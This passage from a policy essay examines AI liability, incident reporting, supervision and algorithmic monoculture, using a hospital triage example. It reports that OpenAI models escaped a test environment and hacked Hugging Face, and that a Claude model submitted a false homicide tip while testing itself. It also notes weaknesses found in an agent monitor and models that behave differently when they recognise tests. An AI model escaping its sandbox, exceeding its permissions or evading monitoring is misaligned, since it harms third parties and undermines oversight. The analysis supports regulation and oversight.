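The important decision is not always made at the same layer. Hilbert cites an American algorithm, used to help decide which patients got extra care, whose fault lay in its objective. Its designers had it predict past medical costs instead of medical need, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. In the triage case, nobody trained the general-purpose model to rank patients, so most of the responsibility probably belongs to deployment and aftercare. The developer's share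 would grow if tests showed that the model ranked patients with stigmatising labels lower whatever its instructions.

The scheme works well as a checklist because it keeps a court from considering only the nurse. It is less convincing as a way to calculate shares of liability. Hilbert argues that a chain of human intentions lies behind every output of current systems. Even if that is true, a judge cannot use it to decide whether the developer should pay 5% or 30%. Hilbert accepts that courts need clearer precedents on this, and would let them hold the parties jointly liable when nobody can separate their contributions.

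A developer's small share of liability in each case can also conceal a large contribution to the overall harm. Suppose a court holds the developer liable for 10% of a €100,000 loss, or €10,000. If the same flaw injures 10,000 patients in different hospitals, the developer's shares add up to €100 million, while each hospital is liable only for its own few patients. A developer that faces claims one at a time may never have to reckon with that total.

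Hilbert's layers do not include a regulator. The article discusses the state separately and recommends a specialised agency that could require approval for the riskiest systems before sale. Existing American evaluation institutes can test models but cannot recall them, and sector regulators such as the FDA can act only within their own fields.

### The legal actions after the 2026 break-ins

The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere have given American courts and agencies a simpler problem, because the companies that developed the models were also running them. By early August, a group of state attorneys general had written to OpenAI, criticising it for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). In Hilbert's terms, they were objecting to a human decision at the deployment layer.

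Florida has asked for the most drastic remedy of any state acting alone. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports. Florida's consumer protection law expressly allows such orders, so Uthmeier argues that the state only has to show it is likely to win, without proving irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*.

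OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and that safety standards should apply to the whole industry. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

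The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of more than 50 pages each. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no enforcement action against either company. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said the logs showed that the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If Ferguson is right, the companies would struggle to blame the software even in a state without a law like AB 316.

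California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into whether the company broke state law. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a duty to prevent cyberattacks both during testing and after release. The subpoena only compels OpenAI to provide information, which the company told CBS News it looked forward to doing (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Alabama had issued its own subpoena in August.

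The main private suit over the Hugging Face break-in comes from a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, rather than from Hugging Face. The group sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. It bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

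AB 316 should prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but the group may still have to prove what the company knew. California's computer-crime law punishes people who "knowingly" access a system without permission, and the federal law requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether the federal law covers a company when an autonomous agent did the hacking. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but the claimant would normally have to have been injured by the break-in.

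In November several non-profits, including Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to bar further development of the most advanced models, arguing that it is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. Granting that request would require a much broader legal theory than holding OpenAI responsible for one break-in.

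A federal court in Florida faces the question of whether a chatbot is a product, which the EU has settled by legislation. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University blame ChatGPT for helping the gunman. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the company had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims as well. If the court agrees that a chatbot is not a product, people injured by AI will more often have to prove carelessness.

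None of these cases would decide how to split a loss among a developer, a builder and a hospital. Most of the government actions rest on consumer protection law, which lets a state challenge a company's practices without tracing one patient's injury through a supply chain.

### Where the division of duties breaks down

Dividing duties works only if each party knows enough to carry out its part. Under the AI Act, the developer's documentation is meant to inform the builder, and the builder's instructions are meant to inform the hospital. But these documents can only cover what somebody has tested. If neither company tested how the system responds when one label in a patient's record changes, the hospital could follow the builder's instructions fully and still leave the woman waiting for three hours.

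Deployers also need to pass information back to developers. A developer cannot see that a hospital has too few nurses on the night shift, or that its records contain twenty years of unflattering remarks about patients. Article 26 requires deployers to tell the developer about dangers they notice, but a hospital will notice very few if it never compares the system's rankings with what later happened to the patients.

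Contracts can also undo the division that a court or legislature intended. Suppose the woman wins €100,000 from the hospital, and the judge considers the builder 60% responsible. The hospital should get €60,000 back from the builder. But if their contract caps the builder's liability at one year's fees, or €15,000, the hospital bears €85,000 of the loss despite being 40% at fault.

The builder can end up in the same position. If the woman sues it under the product liability rules instead, it has to pay her the full €100,000, whatever its contract with the hospital says. The developer's terms may then cap any repayment to the builder at €5,000, even if the defect was in the model. Lawyers summarising the UK statement on Mondaq call companies in this position the "squeezed middle". The AI Act requires a builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but leaves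 them free to decide who bears the losses. A legislature could forbid caps on liability for personal injury between companies in the chain, although developers would probably charge more for medical uses or refuse them.

Small deployers may be unable to compensate the people they injure. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small company that breaks its duties as a deployer is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A clinic with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. That limit keeps a fine from closing the clinic, but an injured patient's losses are just as high as they would be at a large hospital. If the clinic can't pay and has no insurance, the patient needs a claim against the builder or the developer.

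When an open-weight model causes harm, there may be no developer to claim compensation from. The new product liability rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the AI Act exempts many open-source models from the duty to give builders documentation. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility from the developers of such models to deployers and users. A clinic that downloads such a model and turns it into a triage tool would then have the duties of both builder and hospital, with no supplier to ask for test results or to share the cost of a mistake.

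## How regulators find out what has been deployed

A clinic could take on all of these duties without any public authority knowing that it uses AI. A government cannot enforce a testing rule on a hospital if it does not know the hospital runs a triage tool. If an injured patient brings a claim, the outcome may also depend on what officials knew or should have known, because under both the human rights cases and the climate opinion, a state's diligence is judged partly on that basis.

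### Registers of AI systems

The EU's AI Act sets up a database in which the builder of a triage tool must register the product before selling it. Public authorities that deploy a high-risk system must also register their use of it, but private deployers don't have to. A health ministry could look up who made the tool and what it is for, but to find a private hospital that bought it, the ministry would have to ask the builder for a list of customers. The registration duties apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they begin with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

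A register also describes a product as it was when somebody filed the entry, so it is poorly suited to AI agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the EU wrote its rules for human operators and static software. They describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people controlled those accounts. A register of deployers would have listed at most those people, and would not have recorded what their agents, about ninety per person on average, were doing. Some proposals would give each agent a verifiable identity and log its actions, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to look.

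### Who has to report an incident, and how fast

Incident reports can alert a regulator to a system it has never heard of. The main rules in Europe and the United States differ in who must report and how quickly.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How soon after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, such as the builder | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
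| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| US medical device rules | Hospital | The manufacturer, and also the FDA after a death | 10 working days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developer | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

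The feverish woman's permanent injury would count as a serious incident under the AI Act, which covers serious harm to a person's health. If the triage tool is a medical device, the builder would instead report her injury under the EU's device rules, on a similar timetable. In the United States, the hospital would have to tell the manufacturer, but only if the law treats the tool as a medical device.

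Sector regulators such as the FDA have an advantage here, because hospitals already know how to report a faulty infusion pump. But somebody at the hospital has to connect the injury with the software. The woman's record would show that she waited three hours with a blood infection on a busy night. That would look like an ordinary delay, so the staff might never open the tool's log.

Sometimes the deployer cannot see the fault. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a bug that Microsoft confirmed in February 2026. For weeks, its Copilot assistant had summarised companies' confidential emails, even though the companies had correctly configured it not to process them.

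Public incident databases partly fill the gap, but they depend on what people have already published, and they mix very different events. In April 2026 the OECD's incident monitor carried an entry headed *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (OECD, 2026), which concerned laboratory simulations in which nobody was harmed. A ministry that counted such entries would learn more about what researchers and journalists were writing than about how often triage tools fail.

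### What frontier developers must tell California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that AI changes so fast that lawmakers may choose the wrong rules if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use in later laws.

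How much evidence regulators receive depends on what counts as a "critical safety incident". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the term covers stealing a model, tampering with it or losing control of it, if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly defines as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is injured, the statute covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

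SB 53, a California law meant to produce evidence about new risks, did not require a report of the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The triage error would not have to be reported either, because nobody lost control of the model and SB 53 gives hospitals no duties.

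Even a report that qualifies can contain little detail. The statutory text published by CounselStack calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Office of Emergency Services has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing annual anonymised summaries (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*), so the public may have to wait until then to learn how many reports were filed in the first year.

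The office also receives information when there has been no accident. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries can cover models still in testing or training, as the ones in the 2026 break-ins were. But the developer both makes the assessment and writes the summary.

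AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California ordinarily gives them 15 days, but only 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed deadline for frontier developers, though a voluntary code of practice asks for a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

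A lower threshold would bring in more reports for someone to read, many of them trivial. California could limit the burden by asking for immediate reports of break-ins and a quarterly list of lesser incidents. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

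### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

An incident in July 2026 shows why a duty to monitor may matter more than a short deadline. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, claiming that it might have information and recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description.

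Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. An outsider who read the instructions beforehand might have noticed this gap, but no regulator had a reason to ask for them.

According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, the model sent the tip late on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and stopped the automated testing. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, found it in their records, marked as spam. No detective had seen it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

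Every fixed deadline in the table runs from when somebody discovers or becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic's nine-day delay after the discovery would have met a 15-day deadline, but not New York's 72 hours. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before telling Australia, so it would have missed both. But a company that rarely checks what its models have done can meet any of these deadlines and still report months late. Even if Anthropic had phoned the police within an hour of the discovery, the police would have waited 72 days instead of 81. A rule requiring developers to check every week which forms their models had submitted could have brought the tip to light by the end of July.

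The tip was probably not covered by any reporting law, because it injured nobody. OpenAI's proposed amendment would not cover it either, since the police found no unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, which fairly describes the harm. In this case, that was partly because of the spam filter, without which detectives might have spent time looking for a person the model had made up.

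Within hours of Anthropic's publication on 9 October, federal officials said that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic had also briefed the Super Intelligence Force, the new federal unit that oversees AI. The United States will therefore find it harder to plead ignorance if a foreign police force receives the next false tip.

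### Whistleblowers and outside tips

Employees sometimes know about a problem long before their company would report it. SB 53 protects people at frontier developers who raise concerns, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who overhears something alarming may have to rely on general employment law.

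Contractors also fall outside that definition, though they can have the relevant knowledge. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the exposure happened before the company knew.

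The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It could also protect a nurse who reports that a hospital's triage tool keeps ranking certain patients too low, once the hospital has duties under the Act. In California, SB 53 would not protect the same nurse, who would have to rely on the state's laws for health workers.

### Inspecting 500 deployers out of 50,000

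A regulator that does not want to wait for reports can inspect deployers itself. Suppose 50,000 organisations deploy high-risk AI and the regulator can afford 500 random inspections a year. Each deployer then has a 1% chance of being inspected in any year, and just under 10% over a decade.

Suppose a hospital saves €20,000 a year by not testing its triage tool and has a 1% chance of being inspected each year. If every inspection finds the breach, the expected cost of breaking the rule is 1% of the fine, so the fine has to exceed €2 million, or 100 times the gain, before testing becomes cheaper. If inspectors find only half of the breaches, the fine has to exceed €4 million. In general, the fine must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of being caught.

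Regulators cannot impose fines that large on small deployers. The clinic with a turnover of €1 million, whose maximum fine under the AI Act is €30,000, faces an expected fine of €300 a year. If testing costs more than that, the threat of a fine gives it no financial reason to test. For a €30,000 fine to outweigh a €20,000 saving, the regulator would have to inspect more than two-thirds of all deployers each year, or over 33,000 of them.

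The regulator can raise the odds of inspection at risky sites by choosing whom to inspect. If incident reports and the builders' customer lists point to 2,000 emergency departments and other risky sites, it could use 400 of its 500 inspections there. Each of those sites would face a 20% chance of inspection, so a fine of just over five times the gain would be enough to deter them. The other 48,000 deployers would share 100 inspections, so deterring them would take a fine of more than 480 times the gain. This may be worthwhile if the regulator has chosen the right sites, which depends on the reports being reliable.

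This calculation assumes that a hospital cares only about money. Many hospitals test their tools because they fear a lawsuit more than a fine, or because their doctors insist on it. But managers who have never met an inspector may treat a 1% chance as zero.

Random inspections are much better at measuring a problem than at deterring it. If 100 of the 500 inspected deployers had not tested their tools, the regulator could estimate that 20% of all deployers had not, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. That would be roughly 10,000 organisations breaking the rule, though the regulator would not know which ones. A ministry with that figure could hardly claim in court that it was unaware of the problem, and it would have a strong argument for a bigger inspection budget.

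### The same staff at five developers

The regulator could instead station its inspectors at a few frontier developers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried something similar at Anthropic in 2026. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

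Placing teams of that size at five developers would take 12 or 13 people. If each works 220 days a year, the same people could instead spend about five and a half days on each of 500 deployers. For roughly the same staff costs, a government could therefore inspect 1% of deployers once or watch all five developers throughout the year. A developer watched all year would not have the 99% chance of escaping notice that it would have under random inspection, so a fine would not need to be 100 times the gain from a breach. The fine would still have to exceed the gain divided by the chance that the team finds the breach.

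METR's visit also suggests how narrow such a team's work can be. The researchers spent eleven weeks mainly on how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI. Their task did not include finding out how hospitals use Claude. They concluded that the models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

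### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. The assessment says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, but that they could still publish their main conclusions and describe much of the missing material in general terms.

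Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason to withhold the details from competitors, and it would apply to a government report too, but it does not explain why a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality should not see them.

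The difference matters because the company's public account was incomplete. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who relied on the public version would have had a less accurate picture than METR. California's quarterly summaries could have the same weakness, since the developer decides what goes into them.

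METR also had access only at Anthropic's invitation, and it could see only what the company agreed to show. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models. An evaluator that depends on invitations has to consider whether harsh findings will prevent it from being invited back. A public supervisor with a statutory right of entry would not have that worry, but it might lack the expertise. The EU's AI Office, for example, already gets technical help from METR, according to METR's website.

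### What a team inside the developer would still miss

Supervisors can review only what a developer has recorded, and there is far too much of it to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. Reading that many transcripts at one a minute, day and night, would take a person more than 900 years. Some of the break-ins dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July and found suspicious transcripts the same day. Supervisors who had asked for that search in May could have found the April break-ins, if they had known what to search for and had software they trusted to do it.

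Monitoring software can fail too. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well when supervisors test it before release and differently afterwards.

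A supervisor at the developer's offices could not see most of what happened to the feverish woman. The supervisor could run thousands of invented patients through the model and find that it ranks people with stigmatising labels too low. The developer's logs might contain her case, if the builder's contract lets the developer keep them, but they would not record that the nurse had no time to question the ranking, or that the woman waited three hours and was permanently harmed. If the builder had used a downloaded open-weight model, the developer would have no logs of her case. Somebody would have to compare the tool's rankings with the hospital's patient records, and if the hospital does not do this itself, an inspector may not arrive to do it for a hundred years.

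## What changes when a few developers supply the models

When many hospitals rent the same model, a supervisor who finds a flaw in it does not have to find it again at each hospital. This makes it attractive to regulate the few large developers. But until someone finds the flaw, it affects all those hospitals at the same time, so deployers that seem independent can fail together.

### Why a better algorithm can produce worse decisions

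Computer scientists use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a farmer who plants a single variety of wheat can lose the whole crop to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock that hits all the decision-makers at once.

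In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list. Had it ranked the candidates itself, it would often have preferred someone else, who would on average have been a better choice than the algorithm's second. Each firm still does better by switching to the algorithm, but partly at the other's expense, because a more accurate rival leaves worse candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can sensibly choose the algorithm and end up with worse employees than if both had ranked the candidates themselves.

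Hospitals don't compete for patients in this way, so the proof doesn't apply directly to triage. But a shared algorithm can also harm particular people. If the feverish woman had left for another hospital, the same model might have ranked her just as low there. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenisation*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three hospitals each misrank 10% of patients. If their mistakes are independent, all three misrank the same patient only 0.1% of the time. If they run identical software, all three misrank the same 10%, and the ratio is 100.

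Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, and depended on how builders adapted it. Failures were more uniform when builders trained only a final layer on top of the shared model than when they retrained all of it. The models tested were tiny by today's standards, but the result suggests that two triage companies renting the same model need not make all the same mistakes.

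### Ten failures a year, or a thousand at once

Suppose *N* deployers each have a probability *p* of a serious failure in a given year, and *r* is the correlation between the failures of any two of them. The expected number of failures is *Np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent deployers. The part inside them comes from the pairs: each deployer can fail along with *N* − 1 others. For 1,000 deployers with a 1% risk each, the formula gives these results:

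| Correlation *r* | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two hospitals, more than triples the standard deviation, because it applies to each of the almost half a million pairs among 1,000 deployers. If the correlation is 1, all 1,000 deployers fail in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99.

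If each failure costs €1 million, a compensation fund that collects €10 million a year will break even on average in every row of the table. If failures are independent, the fund needs only a modest reserve. If they are perfectly correlated, it may pay nothing for decades, but it could also owe €1 billion in its first year. Private insurers are reluctant to cover such a risk, so taxpayers are more likely to bear the cost.

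*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation between pairs does not determine how likely it is that everyone fails together. Take three hospitals that each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But suppose there are four equally likely outcomes: all three fail, or only the first, only the second or only the third does. Any two hospitals are still uncorrelated, yet all three fail together one time in four. A ministry that wants to prepare for the worst year therefore cannot rely on the average correlation alone, and has to consider what could hit every deployer at once, such as a faulty update to a shared model.

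### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of one model often make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model answered forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.68. By the formula above, ten such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, since 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) is 1.4. When the ten traded with one another in a simulated market, they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone.

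Buying models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

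Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random, gave it the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had instead chosen applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Presumably some of the 20% were unsuited to the job and human recruiters would have rejected them too, so the gap overstates the harm done by the models.

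More recent models still fail on the same problems. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, every model failed on the same 7.9% of tasks.

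Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models that fail more independently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how well each pair's answers compressed together. Models whose answers compress well together probably produce text in similar ways. Tieman and Markou then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, using a score on which 0 is the level expected by chance. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the shared errors beyond chance but did not eliminate them. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning had no effect on shared errors.

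Some studies probably exaggerate the problem of different models making the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so the errors of three people working independently would also be correlated.

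Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a more general version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, although two of them worked on the earlier studies that raised the concern. Models may agree because some questions are easy and others are hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement in two large datasets shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they could only identify hard questions by how many models got them wrong, so a flaw shared by all the models would look like difficulty. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, but it returned as they added other companies' models for comparison.

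A regulator, unlike a compensation fund, needs to know whether 1,000 hospitals misrank a patient because the case is hard or because they share a flawed model. A second supplier's model would make the same mistake on a hard case, and experienced nurses might too, but that model or a nurse with time to think could catch a mistake caused by a flaw in the shared model. A ministry could find out which it is by giving the same invented patients to several models and to a group of nurses.

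These experiments did not measure failures at real hospitals, so their correlations cannot directly replace *r* in the formula. Differences in staffing and patient records should make hospitals fail more independently than models do in an exam. An update that reaches every hospital on the same night would make their failures less independent.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulators start with the largest developers, with special rules for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The rules would cover everything risky the company does, including how it trains models, protects its secrets and vets its staff.

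A developer that keeps changing its models and running them on its own servers is more like a bank than a drug maker. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because it can make a safe account risky overnight by mismanaging its affairs.

The usual alternative is to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at maths and programming, but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. A rule could instead apply to models that show dangerous behaviour, but then developers would have a reason not to look for it.

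The break-ins of 2026 strengthen Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, because a duty on the company could have covered OpenAI's test environments, and a rule about products on sale would not have. The duty could be as light as regularly disclosing new capabilities and the tests behind them, or as heavy as the constant inspection of a nuclear plant. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these.

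A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a trick would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies below the threshold, and suggest large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

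The proposal would also do little for the woman in the emergency room. It is meant for dangers such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a developer could comply fully without testing whether its model can rank patients. Because many customers depend on the same developer, a legislature could add a duty for the developer to warn every customer with a similar use when one reports a dangerous error, so that a report from one careful hospital would reach many less careful ones.

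### Rules for particular uses

The same model can be harmless when it drafts a hospital's letters and dangerous when it ranks the hospital's patients. The best reason for regulating uses is that a rule can treat these two differently. Such a rule also works in countries with no frontier developer, and it applies whether the hospital rents a model or downloads one. The high-risk part of the EU's AI Act takes this approach.

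Ball and Ramakrishnan think that such rules are often more burdensome than rules for developers, because they cover far more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. On a literal reading, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. They also worry that senior managers would take over planning how a company adopts AI, although general-purpose technologies usually spread better through decentralised experiments.

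Much of this is an objection to loose drafting. A rule limited to software that ranks emergency patients would not affect anyone's job advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan's more fundamental objection is that a deployer cannot detect or correct some of the flaws that a model acquires in training. A hospital can find wrong rankings by checking the tool against its own patients' records, but it has no realistic way to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer has to do that work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept in turn that some rules about uses may be justified.

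### Private overseers with public authority

A government that wants to examine developers needs staff who understand frontier models, and developers pay such people very well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and supervise several private bodies to do the work instead. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a higher standard of care. In return, the developer could not be sued for damages over its customers' misuse of its models.

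The best argument for this is speed. A private body can hire at market salaries and change its technical standards without waiting for a legislature. If several bodies compete, the government can also see which methods work. Ball adds that developers who share safety information directly with one another may break competition law, so they need a go-between.

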